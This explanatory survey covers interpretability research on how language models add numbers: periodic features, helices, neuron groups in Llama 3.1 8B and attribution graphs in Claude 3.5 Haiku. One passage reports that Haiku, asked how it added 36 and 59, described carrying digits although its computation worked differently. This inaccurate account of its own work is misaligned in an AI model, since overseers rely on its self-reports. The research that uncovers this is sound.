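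He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU, then replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with $x$ or $x^3$. ReLU is half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and with balanced phases the $x$ parts cancel across neurons, so only the $|x|$ part contributes to the output.

These networks use many neurons partly because their activation function is ReLU. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that two neurons are enough if each computes a sine, while a ReLU network has to build the wave from straight segments.

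None of this explains why training finds waves. As *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out, training doesn't have to discover waves just because they can solve the task. For networks with small starting weights, He and colleagues showed that the frequencies within a neuron grow independently, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between input and output outgrows the rest.

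### What changes in a model trained on text

The formula depends on a symmetry of modular addition. Moving every number one step around the circle leaves the problem unchanged, so the task doesn't favour one neuron phase over another. Ordinary addition lacks this symmetry because it has a smallest number and no wrap-around, and some numbers are much more common in text than others. A language model can still have groups of neurons with evenly spread phases, but the task doesn't require this. Range rules such as "between 150 and 180" also have no counterpart on a circle where all points are equivalent.

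The small networks are also trained only on modular addition. Training continued until weight decay had removed most of what the five frequencies didn't need, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of analysis most completely. In a language model, the layers that do arithmetic also predict names, grammar and code, so the part of a neuron's activity that looks like noise on sums may be useful for those other tasks.

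Depth is another difficulty. The small transformers have one layer, whereas the neurons that produce sums in Llama 3 8B are spread over 16 layers. Even for modular addition, Zhong and colleagues found clean circles less often in deeper networks, in only 6% to 12% of the transformers with two to four layers. Each extra layer also adds approximation errors, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way.

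Researchers wrote the proofs for the small networks by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to generate them automatically for a language model with 33 million weights that writes English stories. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. The proof is easier if each neuron depends mainly on one feature at a time. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts on average for 30% of the total size of the features' inputs to a neuron. An extra penalty during training raised this to 60% and barely reduced reconstruction accuracy. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but guarantee nothing about the whole model.

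## How pretrained models combine two numbers on circles

A pretrained model has an advantage over small networks that learn modular addition from scratch, because its number tokens already have positions on circles, but its layers may not add by combining those positions. Zhou and colleagues made an early attempt to find out whether they do, using GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers, each up to 260, in prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93". Every answer up to 520 is a single token in this model. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of unseen sums right.

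### Approximate size and exact remainders

The researchers first applied the logit lens to the residual stream after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the number with the highest score was rarely the right answer but often within 10 of it. In later layers, the top-scoring number converged on the exact sum.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the lens to the output of each attention block and MLP separately. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and the attention block in layer 40 raised those of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. Other components raised the logits of all numbers near 108. They call the contributions that depend on remainders "classification" and those that raise all nearby numbers "approximation".

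To test whether the model needs both, they built a filter. The logits that a component adds to the answers from 0 to 520 form a sequence, which a Fourier transform splits into waves with periods of 520, 260, 173 and so on down to 2. The researchers drew the line at a period of 10.4. Waves with periods of 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 therefore count as fast, and everything longer counts as slow. The filter replaces a component's output $x$ with the nearest vector $y$ whose logits contain none of the unwanted waves:

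$$\min_y \|y-x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B F W_U\, y = 0$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix for the number tokens, $F$ is the Fourier transform, and $B$ selects the frequencies to remove. The solution is a linear projection, so the researchers could apply it to every attention block or every MLP while the model ran. The table gives the model's accuracy with those frequencies removed.

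| Components filtered | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors differed as the account predicts. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2 give 108 and 118 the same score, so they cannot prevent such errors. Without fast waves in the attention blocks, the answers were about the right size but off by up to 5.

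Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate and attention blocks mainly classify, but the last row of the table complicates this. Removing the fast waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points when the attention blocks still supply them, but by 51 points when they don't. The MLPs evidently contribute remainders too, and the attention blocks can compensate when the MLPs' contribution is removed. The filter also acts on a component's output, so it cannot determine where the model computed a remainder. An attention block in layer 40 might only be passing on one that an earlier MLP computed.

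Another experiment kept only one wave in the output of every component. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answer was correctly odd or even in 99.6% of cases. With only the period-520 wave, the answer was wrong about 96.5% of the time, but the wrong answers clustered around the right one. Neighbouring numbers are hard to tell apart on a slow wave, just as they are on a large circle. On a wave with a height of 1 and a period of 520, the number next to the peak scores only 0.00007 less.

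### Where the fast waves came from

To see whether pretraining mattered, the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on the same sums from random starting weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and all its wrong answers were within 2 of the right one. Neither its embeddings nor its logits had peaks at the high frequencies, so it seems to have learned approximation without classification.

The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, reached only 54% accuracy when trained from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the number embeddings of a pretrained model, froze them, and started all other weights at random, it reached 100% in each of five runs. The periodic peaks then appeared in the outputs of most of its layers, so the pretrained embeddings alone were enough to lead training to the more precise method.

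The small models that Fu and colleagues trained only on six-digit addition also acquired such features, so the features can come from sources other than text. Those models had to produce the answer in several tokens, whereas Zhou and colleagues' models produced the whole sum in one.

Fine-tuning on thousands of sums might also have created a method that ordinary language models lack, so Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-J and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-weight model from Microsoft, without extra training, giving each model four solved examples in the prompt. The logits again had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. This shows that the waves are present, but not how the models produce them from two separate numbers.

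### Two helices at one position

Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to trace how GPT-J produces the sum of two numbers below 100, which it gets right 80.5% of the time. They propose that it uses the Clock algorithm on the helix, the combination of circles and a line that represents each operand. Attention heads first copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 then turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

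For their first piece of evidence, they fitted the residual stream at "=" with the helix formula, using $a+b$ as the number, and patched in the fitted vectors as they had done for the operands. At some layers, this nine-function fit did better than the 27 strongest principal components of the real activations.

They then needed to tell which components build the sum and which output it. Ordinary activation patching measures a component's total effect, including its effect through later components. Path patching measures the direct effect by letting the component's changed output reach only a chosen destination, in this case the logits. If the direct effect is nearly all of the total, the component writes to the answer itself, and if it is only a small part, the component mainly provides input to later ones.

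GPT-J has 448 attention heads. Patching just 20 of them at the last position had 83.9% of the effect of patching all 448. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these 20 by their ratio of direct to total effect and by which helices could reproduce their output:

| Helices in the output | Heads | Mostly in layers | Positions they attend to | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 11 | 9–14 | The operands | Later MLPs |
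| $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ | 4 | 15–18 | The operands and the last position | Later MLPs |
| $a+b$ | 5 | 24–26 | The last position | The logits |

To test the sorting, they replaced each head's output with the kind of helices its row allows, and let the five heads in the bottom row affect only the logits. With these changes, the 20 heads kept almost 80% of their effect. Even when they forced the four mixed heads into one of the other two groups, 70% of the effect remained.

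The five late heads get the sum from earlier MLPs and add it to the logits. If GPT-2 XL has similar heads, that would explain why filtering its attention blocks removed the remainders even though those blocks may not have computed them.

Eleven of GPT-J's 28 MLPs (14, 16 to 23, 26 and 27) account for 95% of the MLPs' effect at the last position. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the helix for $a+b$ reproduces more and more of each MLP output's effect, and most of that effect is indirect. At layer 19, the fit gets worse and the direct effect rises. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret this as the point where the model stops building the sum and starts reading it out.

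### A formula for what each neuron reads

GPT-J has about 459,000 MLP neurons, too many to patch one at a time, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect from gradients. They kept the top 1% (4,587 neurons) and set the rest to their average activations. The model still completed 80% of the prompts.

For each of these neurons, they looked at the preactivation, the weighted sum of inputs that the neuron computes before its nonlinear function. Plotted over all pairs of operands, the preactivations repeat with periods of mainly 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers modelled each neuron's preactivation $p$ as

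$$p(a,b)=\sum_{s\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\Big(\alpha_s s+\sum_{T}\beta_{s,T}\cos\frac{2\pi(s-\mu_{s,T})}{T}\Big)$$

where $T$ runs over the four periods. Each $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is a strength, and each $\mu$ shifts a wave so that it peaks at the right number. A neuron thus gets 27 adjustable values to describe its preactivation on 10,000 prompts. If a neuron's largest term is a period-10 wave in $a+b$ that peaks at 5, for example, it is most active on sums that end in 5, which a researcher looking for heuristic neurons would label "the result ends in 5".

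When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real preactivations with these fits and averaged out all other neurons, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. Neurons with larger effects tended to have better fits. The terms in $a$ and $b$ dominate in the earlier of the 11 MLPs, while the terms in $a+b$ dominate from layer 19 onwards.

The formula describes what neurons read, but their effect on the answers is harder to summarise. About 700 of the 4,587 neurons account for 80% of the direct effect on the logits, and 84% of those are in layer 19 or later. A neuron that reads a wave with period 10 often also raises and lowers answers with period 10, but the researchers found these output patterns too complicated to describe with simple sines and cosines. Replacing some neurons with their averages raised the correct answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy. The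 researchers left this unexplained, though they suspect that the replacement helps a few prompts a great deal and doesn't help the others.

### The step that GPT-J did not reveal

Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know how the MLPs compute the helix for $a+b$ from the helices for $a$ and $b$. They suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities, as the Clock algorithm does, but they couldn't isolate that computation.

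This is a substantial gap, because a helix for $a+b$ at the last position shows the format of the result and not the method. An MLP that had memorised every pair of operands and output the matching point on each circle would pass the same fitting test. The neuron formula doesn't settle the matter either. A preactivation is a weighted sum, and weighted sums of $\cos wa$ and $\cos wb$, with $w = 2\pi/T$, never contain their product. The product has to come from the nonlinear function that follows. Squaring such a sum, for instance, produces

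$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)^2=\cos^2 wa+\cos^2 wb+\cos w(a+b)+\cos w(a-b)$$

which contains the wanted wave in $a+b$ along with three terms that other neurons would have to cancel. Many different arrangements of neurons could do this, and the Pizza networks show that training does find more than one.

The evidence was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. The helix still described the operands well, but the helix for $a+b$ restored less of the effect at the last position than in GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark thought the cause might be Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities. The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, so this design could also make the missing step easier to see.

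### A search for the layer where the inputs meet

Feucht and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary sums and on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" They wanted to find the point where the model switches from representing two separate inputs to representing a result.

Their method, distributed alignment search, extends activation patching. Swapping a whole activation vector transfers everything in it, so the researchers instead looked for a small set of directions that carry one particular quantity. They took two prompts, "six months after October" and "two months after April". If a set of directions carries only the starting month, swapping the activations along those directions from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October. With $R$ for a matrix whose columns are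 $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched vector is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

where $h_o$ comes from the prompt being answered and $h_c$ from the other prompt. Everything outside the $k$ directions stays as it was. Training adjusts $R$, but not the model, until the model gives the predicted answer as often as possible. The researchers used 3,584 pairs of prompts for training and 512 others for testing. They repeated the search after every attention block and every MLP, with up to 16 directions.

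The table shows how often the swap gave the predicted answer on test pairs around the MLP of layer 18, at the last position.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often after the layer 18 MLP than before it. So for months, weekdays and hours, the two inputs are still separate when they enter this MLP, and it outputs a result. For plain addition, the result is just as clear, but the inputs are much harder to separate before the MLP. The model may already have partly combined them by then, or the operands may share directions in a way that the search cannot separate.

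A high score alone is not conclusive, because the search optimises the directions to make the swap succeed. The agreement between four separate searches, one per task, is more convincing. They all found the transition at the same MLP, and their directions overlap far more than random ones would.

### Six months after August is 14

Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle at the month's own token, but its accuracy suggests that it doesn't answer by moving six steps around that circle, which would be modular addition with a period of 12. If January counts as 1, the model gets every month right when the sum stays within 12, but its accuracy drops to 55% when the answer goes past December. Going past December should make no difference on a circle. The researchers also couldn't reliably find a circle of months at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the result first appears.

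Feucht and colleagues therefore tested whether the model adds ordinary numbers first. They patched activations from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, along the directions that carry the result in either task. At layer 18, this made the model answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. The patch worked about as often as the model correctly answers comparable month questions without it, and at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks.

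The researchers also patched in the opposite direction. When they took activations from "six months after August" and put them into an unrelated sum, the model output 14. It never output a month. Three months and fifteen months after December are both March, yet patching from them produced different numbers. The model therefore holds the full sum at this stage, not the month it stands for. For month questions that the model answers wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", patching still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of attempts. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the number into a month.

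For months, the patched sum was sometimes 100 too large, as in 114 instead of 14, and the success rate of just over 60% counts these cases as correct. The researchers suggest that the model never needs a hundreds digit for months, so the patch leaves that digit undetermined. For weekdays, every patched sum was four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

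### 28 neurons in six groups

The researchers next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that produce the sum. For each neuron, they calculated what share of its output vector's length lies along the directions that carry the result, and kept the neurons with a share above 0.4. They chose this threshold by eye because only a few neurons score high. For plain addition, 28 neurons passed. These 28 include all 16 neurons found for months, all 15 for weekdays, and all but one of the 26 for hours.

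The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over all prompts with the same sum and found that these averages rise and fall in regular waves as the sum increases. The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with a period of 5 writes into the plane of the period-5 circle. The output vectors of different groups are perpendicular, so each group can set the angle on its own circle without changing the angles on the others.

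In a gated MLP, neuron $i$ has two input vectors, $g_i$ (the gate) and $u_i$, and its activation is

$$a_i(h)=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. On the calendar and clock tasks, Feucht and colleagues found that about 17 of the 28 neurons have what they call a split pattern. One vector responds mainly to the starting value and the other mainly to the amount to add. For example, one neuron with period 5 has a gate that is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other vector responds when the number of added hours is one more than a multiple of 5. The remaining neurons have a mixed pattern, in which both vectors respond to both inputs.

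The researchers suggest that the split lets the model use the multiplication to combine two separate pieces of information. Some trigonometry shows how this could produce a sum. Suppose that one neuron's activation is the product of two cosines and another's is the product of two sines:

$$\cos wa\,\cos wb=\tfrac12\cos w(a+b)+\tfrac12\cos w(a-b)$$

$$\sin wa\,\sin wb=-\tfrac12\cos w(a+b)+\tfrac12\cos w(a-b)$$

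If the two neurons write in opposite directions, the terms in $a-b$ cancel, leaving $\cos w(a+b)$, the product that the Clock algorithm needs. The real neurons can only approximate it because SiLU treats positive and negative values differently.

The evidence doesn't show that Llama adds this way. The measure for a split pattern only requires each vector to overlap at least 1.5 times as much with one input's directions as with the other's, and it doesn't check that the two vectors favour different inputs. More importantly, all 28 neurons have mixed patterns on plain addition. The experiment comes closest to showing the missing step on questions about hours and months. For "36+59=", how the neurons multiply is still unclear.

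### 18 + 4 as arrows on four circles

The researchers worked through the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00. For each period, the positions of 18 and 4 determine where their sum should lie:

| Period | Remainders of 18 and 4 | Remainder of 22 | Angle of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 and 4 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 and 4 | 2 | 36° |

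Each neuron contributes an arrow in the plane of its circle. The arrow's direction comes from the neuron's fixed output vector and its length from the activation. A negative activation reverses the arrow. For example, three neurons in the period-5 group might have output vectors of length 1 at 108°, 180° and 324°, and activations of 1, 1 and −0.5. The first two arrows add up to one of length 1.62 at 144°. The third is reversed, so it also points to 144°. The total has a length of 2.12 and points to the right answer, although neither of the first two arrows points there on its own.

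In the real model, the summed arrows for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 all point in about the right direction. The period-5 group has six neurons, too few to have one for each of the 25 possible pairs of remainders. When the researchers moved the starting hour forward and kept the number of added hours fixed, the group's summed arrow roughly followed the correct angle.

These four circles can't be used to distinguish the answer, 22:00, from 2:00, because 2 and 22 differ by 20, which is a whole number of turns on all four. The circles with periods of 50 and 100 could separate them, but the neurons for those periods are barely active on this prompt. The information that separates the two times must come largely from other neurons in layer 18 or from other layers.

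### Removing the neurons

The next table gives the model's accuracy after different interventions on layer 18. For the calendar and clock tasks, it covers additions of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons left in the MLP | The 28 set to zero | The 28 with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, 1–100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
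| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

Reversing the neurons' signs does more damage than removing them. This makes sense if the groups set angles, because a reversed arrow points half a turn away and adds support for a wrong number. On the period-10 circle, that number is 5 off. The neurons also matter when the wording changes. For example, removing them cut accuracy from 95% to 50% on a differently phrased question about weekdays.

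The two neurons with period 2 show what a single group contributes. One is active when the sum is odd, and the other only when both numbers are even. (The description leaves out two odd numbers, whose sum is also even.) Their output vectors are almost parallel, but the second neuron's activation is always negative, so their contributions point in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero on the months task, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. The model could still approximate the answer but was less able to rule out the neighbouring months. Zhou and colleagues had caused similar small errors in GPT-2 XL by filtering the fast waves out of its attention blocks.

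### How much of the addition the circles explain

The 28 neurons are only part of the mechanism for addition. Feucht and colleagues changed only the MLP of layer 18, so the other 31 layers could still represent the operands, move them to the last position and turn the sum into a token. When they kept only the 28 neurons in that MLP, most of the new errors in plain addition occurred where both operands were large. They conclude that their threshold probably missed neurons with long periods, which would also fit the problem with 2:00 and 22:00.

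A more serious doubt about the circles is that resetting their angles steered the model to another sum only when the researchers also enlarged the circles tenfold, and even then the results varied from prompt to prompt. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of the research, acknowledges in a footnote that this leaves the account incomplete.

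The swaps from the alignment search replaced 16 directions without enlarging them, and the model gave the predicted sum 96.6% of the time. The circles measured by the probes must therefore capture only part of what the model uses in those directions.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (*Beyond the Readout*, 2026) measured how large that part is. They ran the alignment search on Llama 3.1 8B and on Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that works with text and images and writes numbers one digit at a time. They ranked the resulting directions by how closely each aligns with the circles. In Llama, the 11 closest directions recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the 11 closest recovered 23% and the other 11 about 7%, and the full effect required all 22 together.

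Setting the angles directly made the intended number the most likely output in 52% of attempts in Llama. In Gemma it did so in about 5%, close to chance, at every layer and position the researchers tried, even though Gemma's activations have a clear period-10 circle from layer 35 onwards. Juan and colleagues conclude that the circles in Gemma reflect the computation but do not control the answer. The account of 28 neurons on six circles may therefore be specific to Llama 3.1 8B, or to models that produce a whole sum as one token.

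Gemma still computes both digits of a sum before it writes the first one. Juan and colleagues divided its 22 directions into 9 that the output layer uses to choose a digit and 13 that have almost no effect on that choice. They then swapped only the 13 between two problems whose answers start with the same digit. The first digit stayed the same with a probability of 0.965, and the second digit changed to that of the other answer in 77.6% of cases.

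## What sparse feature dictionaries show about addition

Researchers who found circles and sums in Llama's activations had first decided what to look for, such as a period or the value of the sum. A sparse dictionary doesn't require such a guess. Researchers train it on general text to reproduce a model's activations, and only afterwards check which of its features are active on "36+59=". Anthropic published two companion papers using this approach in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

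### From a transcoder to a graph

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the estimated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

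where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The estimated output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ adds up what the features of all layers so far write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Training minimises the squared error of these estimates plus a penalty for active features. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

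Replacing all the MLPs with the estimates often changes the model's behavior. The researchers tested this on an 18-layer research model with a dictionary of 10 million features, using prompts that the original model got right without being very confident. The two versions had the same most likely token for 50% of the prompts.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

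$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct routes between them.

An attribution graph shows features, embeddings, errors and logits as nodes, and these contributions as arrows. A program removes the nodes that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

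### Operand plots

Ameisen and colleagues ran both models on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. (The 18-layer model does much better with the prefix "calc:".) Haiku got every sum right and the 18-layer model 98.6%. For each feature, they plotted the activation at "=" on a grid with one operand on each axis, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. They sorted the features into three types:

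| Type of feature | Pattern on the grid | Examples for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Horizontal or vertical lines | Add a number ending in 9; add a number near 57 |
| Lookup table | Separate points or a patch | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9; a number near 36 plus one near 60 |
| Sum | Diagonal stripes | The sum ends in 5; the sum is near 92 |

The researchers used these plots to correct some of their labels. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they mistook the lookup feature for 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it. The two are easy to tell apart on the grid, where sums ending in 5 fill 1,000 of the 10,000 cells, but only 100 cells combine a first number ending in 6 with a second number ending in 9.

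### Two paths to 95

In Haiku's graph for 36+59, one path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 contributes to the lookup feature for "near 36 plus near 60", which contributes to a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for the final digits 6 and 9 activate the lookup feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is closest to 92. A third path in the full graph has intermediate precision.

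Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics", in contrast to the bag of heuristics in the neuron study, because simple features combine into more specific ones. The pattern extends beyond this one sum, since the weights between features don't depend on the prompt and connect the lookup features for both 6+9 and 7+8 to features for numbers ending in 5.

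The lookup step has a mathematical reason. Attention copies information about the two operands to "=" separately, so the input to a feature there starts out as $u(a) + v(b)$, one term for each operand. For any such sum,

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each operand and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. Its totals for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same combined value as its totals for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs of problems use the same first and second operands. If the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, it must therefore also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It means that no feature computed in one step from separate operands can be active on all these sums of 5 and only when the sum is 5.

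A feature for a single pair of digits avoids the problem. It can receive 1 if the first number ends in 6 and another 1 if the second ends in 9, and activate only if the total exceeds 1.5. Later features can then combine the pairs that lead to the same last digit. However, Lindsey and colleagues describe the real lookup feature as responding to 6 and 9 in either order. By the same argument, it must either respond to 6+6 or 9+9 as well, or depend on earlier features that have already combined the operands.

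### Suppressing the features

The graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They set a group of features to the negative of their normal activations and measured the effect on later features and on the answer.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, while the feature for sums near 92 remained mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, with the tens digit still right. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 would fit the model adding 9 to itself, but when they suppressed the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would suggest. Suppressing the features for the operands' approximate sizes weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

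Suppressing the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the later feature for 95 spread them more widely.

These results are good evidence that Haiku handles size and last digit partly separately, but weaker evidence for each arrow in the graph. The researchers reversed the features because setting them to zero often has too little effect, and they generally chose the range of layers where an intervention worked best. They also kept attention fixed, which makes a feature's direct effect on the next feature almost certain to match the graph. The effects further along, especially on the answer, are more informative.

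### The same features in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sums. In a table of astronomical observations, each measurement lasts 38 or 39 minutes and one begins at minute 6. The feature is active where the model predicts the end time, minute 45. It is also active in a table of business costs that rise by almost $9,000 a row, from $26,880 to $35,820.

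The most surprising example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 helps predict the year of publication, 1995, from the volume number and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as the lookup account implies. The lookup feature has little direct influence on the output here, so much of the effect came through later sum features.

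The model can use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) \* 3", Haiku correctly gives 27. The features for 4+5 raise the score of 9, but other features indicate that a multiplication remains, and together these features activate the steps that lead to 27.

### How the model says it adds

After Haiku answered "95", Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method taught in school, but the graph shows the model estimating the size of the sum and looking up its last digit in parallel. The graph for the answer in this conversation had the same kinds of features as the one for the short prompt, so the change of format doesn't explain why Haiku's description differs from the graph.

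Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method for adding emerged because it made predictions more accurate. The explanation therefore need not describe the computation. The reply is partly right, since Haiku does combine the digits 6 and 9, but the graph contains no step in which it adds 3, 5 and a carried 1.

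### Neurons as an alternative to features

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and it would be unnecessary if the model's own neurons gave equally small circuits. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two and found that dictionary features scored better on every measure they used. They selected neurons by zeroing all those below an activation threshold. Arora and colleagues object that this isn't a direct comparison, because the earlier study didn't trace neurons with the gradient-based method it used for features.

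They made their own comparison on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 sentence pairs to rank the units and 40 other pairs to test the resulting circuits. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much of the model's preference remained after they removed the circuit. If the circuit is complete, almost none should remain.

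Circuit size depended heavily on the choice of unit. Earlier studies often treated the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as "neurons", although every hidden neuron contributes to each coordinate. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of these coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features when the researchers ranked units with integrated gradients, a standard method that averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. The gap closed when they used RelP, which calculates a single gradient through a simplified, nearly linear copy of the model. The resulting circuits of about 200 neurons were faithful and almost complete. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits of hidden neurons were again far smaller than those of output coordinates and about as good as those of autoencoder features.

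A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness.

The main comparison concerns grammar, but an appendix looks for Haiku's addition features among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers asked the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and estimated each neuron's contribution to the output. They then measured how well that contribution separates sums with a given property from other sums. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random sum with the property gets a higher contribution than a random sum without it. A value of 0.5 means the neuron is uninformative, and 1 or 0 means perfect separation. The table lists the properties they tested:

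| Property of the sum | Already known from Haiku's features? | Example neuron in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Yes | Layer 21, neuron 10677: sums ending in 1 (AUROC 0.999) |
| Remainder on division by n | No | Layer 21, neuron 9178: odd sums |
| Tens digit | Yes | Layer 28, neuron 9549: tens digit 1 (AUROC 0.891) |

For each of the ten last digits, at least one neuron had an AUROC above 0.9. Searches for remainders on division by 3, 7 and 9 served as a control, because base-10 addition has no obvious use for them. These searches gave AUROCs between 0.4 and 0.6. The tens-digit neurons were less precise. Arora and colleagues suspect that these neurons respond to the approximate size of the sum rather than its tens digit, which would match the size path in Haiku.

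As with Haiku's features, examples from ordinary text were a poor guide to what these neurons do. One neuron separates sums ending in 7 from other sums almost perfectly, but its automatically generated description is about years, with 2017 and 1797 as examples.

All three rows of the table describe the sum, so they correspond to Haiku's sum features. The appendix doesn't test for neurons that respond to a pair of final digits, so it confirms the end of Haiku's two paths in another model, but not the lookup step.

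### What the graph leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest dictionaries have an average reconstruction error of 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. In a graph, this error appears as error nodes, which contribute to later features but have no inputs, so the graph doesn't show what produced them. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

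An accurate reconstruction could also come from a different computation. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the 18-layer model and in its transcoder version and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

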